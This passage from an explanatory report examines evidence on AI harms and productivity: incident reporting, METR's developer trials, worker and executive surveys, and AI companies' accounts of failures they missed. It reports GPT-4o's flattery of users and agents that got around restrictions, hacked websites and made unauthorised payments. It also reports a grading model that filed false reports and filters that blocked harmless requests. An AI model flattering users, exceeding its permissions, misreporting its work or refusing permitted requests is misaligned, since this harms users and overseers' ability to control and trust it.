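Lowering the threshold for reports would catch more incidents like the Medicare breach, but it would also create more noise, which is probably the most serious objection. Suppose a company handles a billion conversations a day, and a filter marks one in 10,000 as possibly harmful. If the company had to report each of these, the regulator would receive 100,000 reports a day, nearly all trivial. Services Australia took a day and a half to open one email, and staff facing this many reports would soon stop reading them.

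A regulator could avoid a flood of individual reports by requiring a full account of each grave event or break-in and only monthly totals for everything else, along with the number of uses. It could also have someone examine a random sample of conversations to estimate how much the filter misses. This would be cheaper and more informative than collecting a report on every incident.

Cost is also a fair objection to monitoring, and not only for companies. Participants in the NIST workshops said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially for agents that work for long periods, and that too few people are qualified to do it. Stein and colleagues add that monitoring can be low in quality if industry pays for it, while independent monitors need both money and access. They suggest that governments begin with cheap methods, such as following public reports of harm, and demand more as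 they learn what is useful. New York's law exempts small firms by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Chatbot conversations can be as private as medical records, and users don't write them for regulators to read. Even with names removed, the time and details of an incident may identify the user. Software such as Anthropic's Clio can summarize usage without showing anyone the conversations. But the more such a tool conceals, the less an investigator can learn from it, and Rao and colleagues note that Clio can't establish what a user intended. The privacy objection has little force in a case like the Medicare breach, where the agent was working for OpenAI and there was no outside user to protect.

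Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or show criminals how to repeat an attack. In response, California keeps incident reports out of public records and publishes an anonymized summary each year. This protects secrets but prevents outsiders from checking whether the state responded sensibly. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have promised full confidentiality.

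The hardest choice in designing a reporting system is whether to use it to learn from failures or to assign blame. Stein and colleagues observe that such systems usually do one or the other. Pharmacists who fear lawsuits keep quiet, as did the factory workers whose managers rewarded low injury counts. Australia's plan to penalise late notification gives companies a reason to report what they know. But the same review suggests a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, under which a company's prompt and honest report could become the main evidence against it. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by protecting companies that search their own records and report what they find, and punishing those that do neither.

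## AI's effect on work in experiments, surveys and usage logs

Incident reports cover harm, so they don't show whether AI saves time at work. Workers can't observe this directly either, because someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it, just as the procurement board in the earlier example never saw how its rejected devices would have performed. Researchers have tried to measure the time saved with randomized experiments, surveys of workers and executives, and usage logs. Their results differ widely, partly because the tools kept improving during the research and partly because each method misses different people and tasks.

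### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve). The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

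Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their task times by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers recorded their own working times, so they knew how long each task had taken, but they misjudged how long the tasks they did with AI would have taken without it. If a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, someone who believes that AI saved 20% must think the job would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. No developer did the same job both ways, so nothing in their experience contradicted that estimate. They also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the lack of feedback is enough to explain the error.

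Experts were further off than the developers. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning specialists, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, predicted 38%. Both groups had read a detailed description of the trial. Earlier experiments may have misled them. In two of these, AI cut coding time by 21% and 56%, but the tasks were artificial. Others measured output in lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase even when no more work gets done.

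The developers were free to ignore AI even on tasks where they could use it, so if they had known when it would help, they should have been no slower than without it. Some of the slowdown may have been a competency trap, since they had years of practice on these projects without AI and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five and against six, but could not settle the other ten.

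The estimated slowdown was also imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. It applied to experts working on code they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned that the trial did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would have the same effect. The models they tested are now long out of date, so the trial is better evidence about people's judgement than about current AI.

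### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The ranges in the table are confidence intervals.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| AI tools | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The latest tools of late 2025, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
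| Time with AI allowed | 19% longer (from 2% to 39% longer) | Returning developers: 18% shorter (from 38% shorter to 9% longer). New developers: 4% shorter (from 15% shorter to 9% longer) |

The central estimates now favoured AI, although both ranges still included the possibility of no effect. But METR (2026) called the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

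A trial can greatly understate AI's effect if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 3 minutes on half of them and 30 minutes on the other half, an average cut of 27.5%. If the developer submits all 50 of the first kind but only 10 of the second, the average cut among submitted tasks is 12.5%. That is less than half the true figure, even if every time is recorded accurately and tasks are randomly assigned. As with selective reporting, a larger sample chosen the same way would not correct the error.

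Patient selection in CAST, the heart drug trial, favoured the drugs, whereas METR's late 2025 trial was biased against AI because developers left out many of the tasks that suited it best. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers had believed that AI helped them, but the trial found no benefit. By the end of the year there probably was a benefit, and the later trial underestimated it. Anyone who had learned from the first METR trial to trust only randomized evidence could then have underrated AI.

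METR also listed several smaller problems. The lower pay may have put off some developers. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of the missing benefit in the data METR released. TFD estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall, with a 12% cut on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour and a 5% cut on the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help them, even if they overestimated how much. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate margins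 of error. The estimated overall saving rose to 20% after a rough adjustment that assumed half the data was missing and resembled the most favourable results in the sample.

The design is hard to fix. METR could tell each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none, which would stop them from withholding particular tasks. But even more developers would then refuse to take part, because some would face weeks without AI instead of a few hours. Higher pay and shorter trials might help, but they would also make each trial less like ordinary work.

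### Seconds saved on simple tasks

Researchers can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by setting the tasks themselves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which reports three studies with a total of 2,691 American adults. They preregistered all three, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Participants used a chat window running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

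In the main study, 600 people predicted how long short tasks would take with and without AI. Another 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do the tasks either with AI or alone.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured saving was small enough to be due to chance. People predicted quite well how long they would take on their own, but using AI took twice as long as they expected. When Yu and colleagues asked about help from a highly intelligent person, participants expected to save only about 11 seconds, so they were not overrating help in general.

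Half the tasks were very easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People took 70.2 seconds on these tasks with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. Across all the tasks, writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average and dealing with the answer took 37.6, so a more capable model would not have saved much time.

Practice did not correct the mistake. In another of the studies, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had just worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Like METR's developers, they had done each task only one way, so they could not compare the two. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be simple inertia. Because it appeared within minutes, it also does not show what people would believe after months of use.

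Time may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar preregistered study with 1,237 participants. People again expected AI to be faster and it was not, but they said the work took less effort. A tired person may reasonably accept ten more seconds in exchange for less thinking. Yu and colleagues also excluded wrong or careless answers before comparing times. These made up 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people using AI, so AI may have slightly improved quality as well.

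These findings provide little evidence about the long tasks that people now give to agents. All the tasks in Yu and colleagues' studies take less than five minutes by hand, so a prompt that takes 49 seconds to write uses up much of any possible saving. If a job takes six hours by hand, ten minutes to describe to an agent and fifty minutes to check, the agent saves five hours when its work is good. If the work is bad and the person has to start again, the hour spent describing the job and checking the work is lost. The saving from agents therefore depends mostly on how often they succeed and how long their work takes to check, and a study of sums and spelling mistakes doesn't measure either one.

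### What workers say

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. METR asked separately about speed and value, because AI can make people much faster at tasks that have little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't really need one.

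The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

The figure for March 2025 is from the same period as METR's first trial. Developers in that trial thought AI had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25, when it had slowed them down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed, so its respondents may have been right about themselves. But their memories of 2025 look much like the belief that was wrong in the only group anyone measured.

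METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans slightly towards thinking that this made them more realistic. It also suggests that they may have given the trial too much weight, which would be a mild form of doctrinal lock-in. Alternatively, AI may help less with the kind of work they do. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured AI's actual effect on respondents' work.

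METR tried to check the most extreme answers, which came from seven people who said on at least two questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. Two of them had public work that METR could look at, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two more, had too little information on another two, and thought that one did have agents doing an impressive amount of work. METR also warns that its respondents may be unusual, since only about 2% of the people it emailed answered.

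Estimates of the total time AI saves depend heavily on extreme answers. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer. Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly. A third said it saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% said eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours that workers reported saving. If they exaggerate as much as some of METR's respondents did, the total is far too high. Such people probably also tend to refuse to join trials that take AI away, so their claims are hard to check by experiment.

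### Estimates from transcripts and code

Records of what people did with AI can be used to check their estimates. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven of METR's technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, which it estimated from the timing of their messages.

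By this measure, the seven worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. When METR asked several of them for their own estimates, this time all gave figures lower than those based on the transcripts.

METR treats the transcript figures as a rough upper limit, so they don't show that people were underrating AI. In 34 test cases, the AI model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of a human's, and usually too high. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without AI. If someone spends four hours coding four times as fast and then four hours in meetings, they get through 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, a speedup of 2.5 instead of 4.

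The largest problem is that people take on different work when AI makes it take less time. If an engineer spends an hour with AI making a tool that would have taken ten hours by hand, the transcript shows a tenfold speedup. But if the engineer would never have made the tool without AI, and would have spent the hour on something equally useful, the real gain is zero. Of eight pieces of work that one METR employee reviewed, between three and four would not have existed without AI. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, the share was 27%.

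Epoch AI, a research institute, used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an engineer by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days included changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total. The figure was 2% a year earlier, based on only 101 days, and 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, based on 422 days.

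The rise is hard to explain without AI, even though the three models' estimates of the hours often differed (for a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest). Epoch AI counted only changes that the project had accepted. This precaution matters because, according to METR's *Notes*, a study published in March 2026 found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests in a standard benchmark. But an accepted change may still be one that nobody would have made by hand, so Epoch AI also calls its figures an upper limit.

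### What executives see

Company executives report much smaller effects than technical workers do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not changed labour productivity (sales per employee) in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

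Workers and executives could both be right. If a third of a company's employees each save two hours in a 40-hour week, the company saves 1.7% of all hours worked. Even if sales rose by the same 1.7%, the increase would be easy to miss among the usual changes in prices, customers and staff. Employees will also use some of the saved time for work that brings in no money, or to go home earlier. Coding agents were not in wide use for much of the three years. The executives also had little experience of their own to draw on, since they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

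Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives over the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and staff numbers that they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4% in most other industries.

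Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because revenue takes time to catch up and misses some improvements in quality. The executives may also have overestimated the productivity gain. Revenue and staff numbers are easier to check than a general impression, but the executives still had to judge how much of each change was due to AI, so their figures for AI's effect are estimates.

Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that the gap between individuals and companies remained in November 2026. A workplace consultant told her that individuals reported gains while their companies saw no results. She also cites an economist's finding that revenue per worker had been flat at large American companies outside the biggest technology firms. The exception was software engineering, where AI had clearly changed how people worked. Peck points out that factories took decades to benefit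 fully from electricity.

The researcher Mark Ma offers another explanation in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). He and his colleagues analysed millions of employees' reviews of their employers and found that firms where employees felt worse about AI were less productive. He argues that companies are cancelling out AI's benefits by laying people off and frightening the rest. But employees of a struggling company may dislike its AI plans because the company is struggling.

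The comparison with electricity may be correct, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the benefits are still coming. A forecast with a date makes it testable. The finance executives expected AI to raise productivity by 3.0% in 2026, and their forecasts of revenue and staff numbers implied gains of more than 2% in highly skilled services. If revenue for 2026 doesn't show gains on that scale, it will be more likely that people overestimated AI's effect and less likely that the benefits are merely delayed.

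### Which tasks people use AI for

Researchers also disagree about what people use AI to do at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of American workers with usage logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The survey ran four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents each time. Respondents gave their occupation and saw the ten tasks listed as most important for it in a US government database. They then marked the tasks they did and the ones they regularly used AI for.

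The companies instead started with conversations and used software to assign each one to a task from the same database. Bick and colleagues sorted all the results into 332 categories and calculated each category's share of AI use. The table shows the largest category from each source.

| Category | Workers' survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
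| Designing computer or information systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organization's operations or activities | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The survey matched the companies' usage logs poorly. Its correlation was 0.11 with OpenAI's logs, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The logs also matched each other poorly, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

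Most of the disagreement comes from a few very large categories, and one category alone accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each company's logs. When Bick and colleagues compared only how the categories ranked, from most to least common, the correlations between the survey and the logs rose to between 0.35 and 0.57. The survey and the logs therefore agree moderately on which uses are more common, but not on how common they are.

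The survey and the software can classify the same editing work differently. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the database lists editing as a task. Many more people edit, but the database treats their editing as part of another task, such as preparing a report or a legal document. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tidy up a contract, the survey can record it as legal work. The software has only the text of the conversation, not the user's occupation, and is likely to label it editing.

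Logs also differ from the survey in that they count conversations. Bick and colleagues express the number of conversations about a task as Cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ, where ωₜ is the task's share of all work, aₜ is the share of that work for which people use AI, and nₜ is the number of conversations each piece of work takes. Suppose writing reports makes up 30% of work, people use AI for 20% of it, and each report takes one conversation. Programming makes up 5% of work, people use AI for 60% of it, and each job takes six conversations. In every 100 pieces of work, people then use AI for six reports and three programming jobs. But the logs contain six conversations about reports and 18 about programming, so people appear to use AI three times as often for programming as for reports, when they use it half as often.

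Other differences come from who and what each source covers. Each company has data only on its own customers, and the OpenAI and Anthropic data left out accounts that employers paid for. Logs contain nothing about people who don't use AI. The survey includes those people, and no task in it had an adoption rate above 70%. But it covers only ten tasks per worker, relies on workers' memory, and doesn't measure how much they use AI for each task. The dates also differ, since the Anthropic data came out in March 2025, before the survey included any questions about tasks.

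Economists have used these logs to estimate which occupations AI affects most, but Bick and colleagues think those estimates are probably inaccurate. The same weakness could mislead a company that relies on its logs to judge risk. A nurse rewording instructions for a patient and a student polishing an essay might both be labeled as editing, although a mistake would matter far more in the nurse's case. The company could check how often this happens by asking a random sample of users what their job is and what the conversation was for, then comparing their answers with the software's labels.

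## AI companies' accounts of problems they missed

An AI company can search its own usage logs, training runs and internal messages, so it can usually explain its mistakes in more detail than any outsider. Its published explanations resemble the case reports doctors write about single patients, except that the company is describing its own mistake. These explanations can show step by step how an error happened but not how common such errors are, and the company decides what to leave out.

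### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the sycophantic update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes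 that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.7 to 6.3, if approval makes up 10% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, if approval makes up 40%. Training favours flattery once approval counts for more than a third of the total, even though neither signal has changed.

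OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, using fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | No problem that stopped the launch |
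| A test for flattery | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery. Its researchers were also studying whether users come to rely on chatbots emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' vague unease, and it launched the update.

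By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, and said it might let volunteers try some versions early. A few days earlier, in a shorter account called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

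### Why OpenAI missed the flattery

OpenAI missed the model's flattery partly because it did not measure it. The change was large enough for the company to recognise within two days of full release, so even a fairly crude test might have caught it.

User approval was also a misleading proxy for helpfulness, as extra heartbeats were for the risk of death. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but people also like being told that they are right. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new training signal, because both depended on what users liked at the time. The US Navy made a similar mistake when it checked the Mark 14 torpedo's depth with a recorder that had the same fault as the torpedo's own sensor.

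Only the testers' evidence was independent of users' approval, but OpenAI gave the users more weight. The software developer Willison (2025) calls this the biggest miss, though he compares the company's account to a good engineering report on a service failure.

The testers' comments may not have been a strong warning at the time. None explicitly mentioned flattery, and OpenAI does not say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they were uneasy about half of those updates, letting any tester stop a launch would cause many false alarms.

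OpenAI also had a commercial reason to value users' approval, since people return to a chatbot they like. Its account doesn't show whether this influenced the launch. The company accepted the new evidence within days, which suggests missing feedback was the main cause. But once users were complaining, its commercial interest also favoured a rollback.

The correction was quick because the change was sudden. If the same increase in flattery had been spread evenly over five updates, users might have got used to it, and restoring the previous version would have removed only a fifth of the increase.

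### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Anthropic disclosed a less noticeable failure in its risk report of 14 August 2026. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover the platforms where paid contractors test and rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models.

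In its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It assumed, in effect, that the filters covered everything that mattered. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped them from recording suspicious conversations, so staff doing ordinary monitoring would have seen no alarms from these platforms even if someone had been misusing the models.

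The Next Web does not report how Anthropic first noticed the gap, but it describes the review that followed. An AI model read everything people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger.

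That conclusion depends on how many bad conversations the AI reviewer missed. Reading a random sample of the unmarked exchanges would not be enough to find out. By the rule of three, if staff read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 133,000 exchanges. A better check would be for Anthropic to identify the deliberate tests that the reviewer should have marked and count how many it did.

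Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the difference between the two ratings is strictly defined. If it isn't, nobody can calculate how wrong the first rating was.

In response to recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic made the same change to a different rating, for the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain of them. Senior staff disagreed about the change, which could turn out to be too pessimistic.

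The same report describes other failures that nobody noticed for a long time. Mowshowitz describes filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data but did not work for several generations of models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security practitioner's commentary, describes an AI agent that deleted many computing jobs while nobody was monitoring it. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Mowshowitz is less troubled by the individual mistakes than by how long they last and how widely they spread. A broken filter is easy to overlook because it removes nothing, just like a working filter when there is nothing to remove. Companies can tell the two apart by regularly sending a harmless test case through every filter.

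### OpenAI's published agent incidents

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI created a public page for cases of agents doing things nobody had authorised. On 16 September it published six cases, along with a new process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later the page listed 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October.

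Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four it added in mid-October all dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September, much as with the Medicare portal breach. It rated two of the four as critical. In several cases, an agent doing an ordinary task ran into a restriction and found a way around it, sometimes after questioning in its written reasoning whether it had permission.

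In its response, OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning and testing, which means it had previously been getting feedback on only part of that traffic. It had also relied on AI models to grade the agents' work. In one of the critical cases, a grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect without consistently flagging problems with how the agent had reached them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that OpenAI's graders probably rewarded undetected cheating, which would make agents more likely to cheat again.

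Some staff did see a warning, so missing feedback does not explain everything. A letter to Anthropic from the US congressman Casar cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but that nobody escalated it. The team may have had no clear way to report it, had a reason not to, or come to regard such behaviour as normal.

OpenAI can monitor its agents more closely, but Forlini notes that nobody has a sure way to prevent such behaviour. The graders can misbehave too, as in the incident of 6 October, when one tried to upload false reports of its findings in an evaluation.

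### How much research covers AI in use

Companies can also study their products' effects on people to find problems, and publish what they find. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) tried to count how often they do. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability.

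The team then searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with eight risky uses or effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Institutions that wrote a paper together shared the credit for it. By this count, 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) dealt with these subjects. Only six company papers fell into the category of effects on behaviour, which includes flattery, persuasion and addiction. The count ended the month before OpenAI released its flattering update.

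The search selected studies by subject rather than method, so the 4% isn't really a count of studies of AI in use. A laboratory test of factual errors would count even if no member of the public had ever used the model. One of the search terms for effects on behaviour was "reward-hacking", which is often a problem in training. The search could also miss a study of lonely people's conversations with chatbots if its abstract used none of the search terms.

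When the team asked two AI models to sort only the papers on testing and evaluation, between 15% and 35% seemed to deal substantially with AI after release, with little difference between companies and universities. Both models left many papers unclassified. The data also omitted papers that appeared only on Meta's website and could not include research that companies kept private. The team deliberately excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models.

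Strauss and colleagues, who want companies to give outsiders more access to their data, argue that companies avoid research that could expose them to lawsuits or hurt sales. They also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic future risks, an explanation that would be closer to doctrinal lock-in. Incentives may well matter, but the share was only slightly higher at universities, which don't sell chatbots. University researchers often lack the data, and the companies that have it may not want to publish what it shows.

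The count is also old. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) described a pilot project with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. OpenAI now has AI models review millions of conversations for problems, including some that users seem not to notice. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. But a drop in mood would be a poor way to find flattery, which usually makes people feel better.

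### Poor judgement or faster correction

These disclosures could mean that AI companies judge their products badly, or that they correct their mistakes faster than older industries did. The delays range from days to more than a year.

| Problem | Time until the company found or stopped it | Time until a public account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, from 24 April 2025 | 3 to 4 days | 8 days for the full account |
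| Gap in Anthropic's filters, from May 2025 | About 11 months | About 15 months |
| Unauthorised payment by an OpenAI agent, 26 June 2026 | 2 to 3 months | About 16 weeks |
| False reports by an OpenAI grading model, 6 October 2026 | 10 days at most | 10 days at most |

Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the 50 years the United States took to restrict leaded petrol. AI companies also keep records of what their products did, and can search them again once they know what to look for. Anthropic, for example, could reread eleven months of conversations. Robert Kehoe's critics lacked this advantage, because nobody in 1965 could measure the lead in the blood of children from 1925.

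The comparison favours AI partly because its slowest corrections have not happened yet. A list made on 16 October can include an incident from 6 October only if the company found it within ten days. An October incident that takes six months to find will be missing, so the newest entries always seem to show quick detection. Likewise, people have used chatbots widely for only about four years, so nobody can yet have discovered a harm that takes ten years to appear. It would be fairer to compare the GPT-4o update to faulty car brakes, which drivers also notice within days.

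The number of mistakes is weak evidence of poor judgement, because a company that searches harder and publishes more will appear to make more of them. Specific decisions are better evidence. OpenAI overruled its testers, and someone there took the warning from late May no further. Anthropic published a confident rating without checking whether its filters covered everyone who used its models.

There is good evidence that AI companies correct problems quickly when users complain, and fair evidence that they do so when they have kept records and have a reason to search them. That reason often came from outside the company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found three cases of its models hacking real websites only after OpenAI's troubles prompted a large review of old tests. There is very little evidence on whether companies quickly correct gradual effects on people who are happy with the product.

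### What selective disclosure hides

In September 2026 outside researchers documented that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, making more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onwards. The company had reportedly known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar cases makes sense if the aim is to illustrate the kinds of failure that occur, but it prevents readers from working out how often each kind happens, because the most common failures have the most similar cases to leave out.

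Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models did not necessarily misbehave seven times as often, because a company that published nothing would have had no incidents in this group.

First accounts also tend to be incomplete. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported signs of OpenAI's agents on a dozen more websites, when the company had given details only of the Hugging Face attack. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

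Companies sometimes withhold details for good reasons, such as to avoid showing others how to repeat an attack, but readers can't check whether those reasons apply. Anthropic had one of its own models compare a draft of the August report with internal records. The model judged the draft largely faithful but objected that one section was more reassuring than the records justified. It also objected to the removal of one of the most informative incidents, because it thought a less specific version would have been safe to print. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not restore the incident.

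Outsiders can roughly estimate what share of its incidents a company discloses by searching for incidents independently and checking how many the company has published. If they find ten and the company has published five of them, it has probably disclosed about half of the incidents of that kind. This works only for incidents that leave public traces, as the wiki edits did.

The companies also disclose almost nothing about excessive caution. In OpenAI's 19 incidents, the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's gap, the company did too little to prevent a problem. When a filter blocks a biology student's harmless question, the student may look elsewhere, and the company has no incident to publish. To find out how often this happens, a company could have biologists review a random sample of blocked requests, then publish the share that were harmless.

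## Outside reviews of AI companies' judgements

An outsider who can read a company's internal records can check the company's account of itself. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's judgements this way in 2026 and kept returning to how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. The speedup is also hard to judge from the inside, because nobody at Anthropic can see how the same year of research would have gone without AI.

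### A survey of 16 employees

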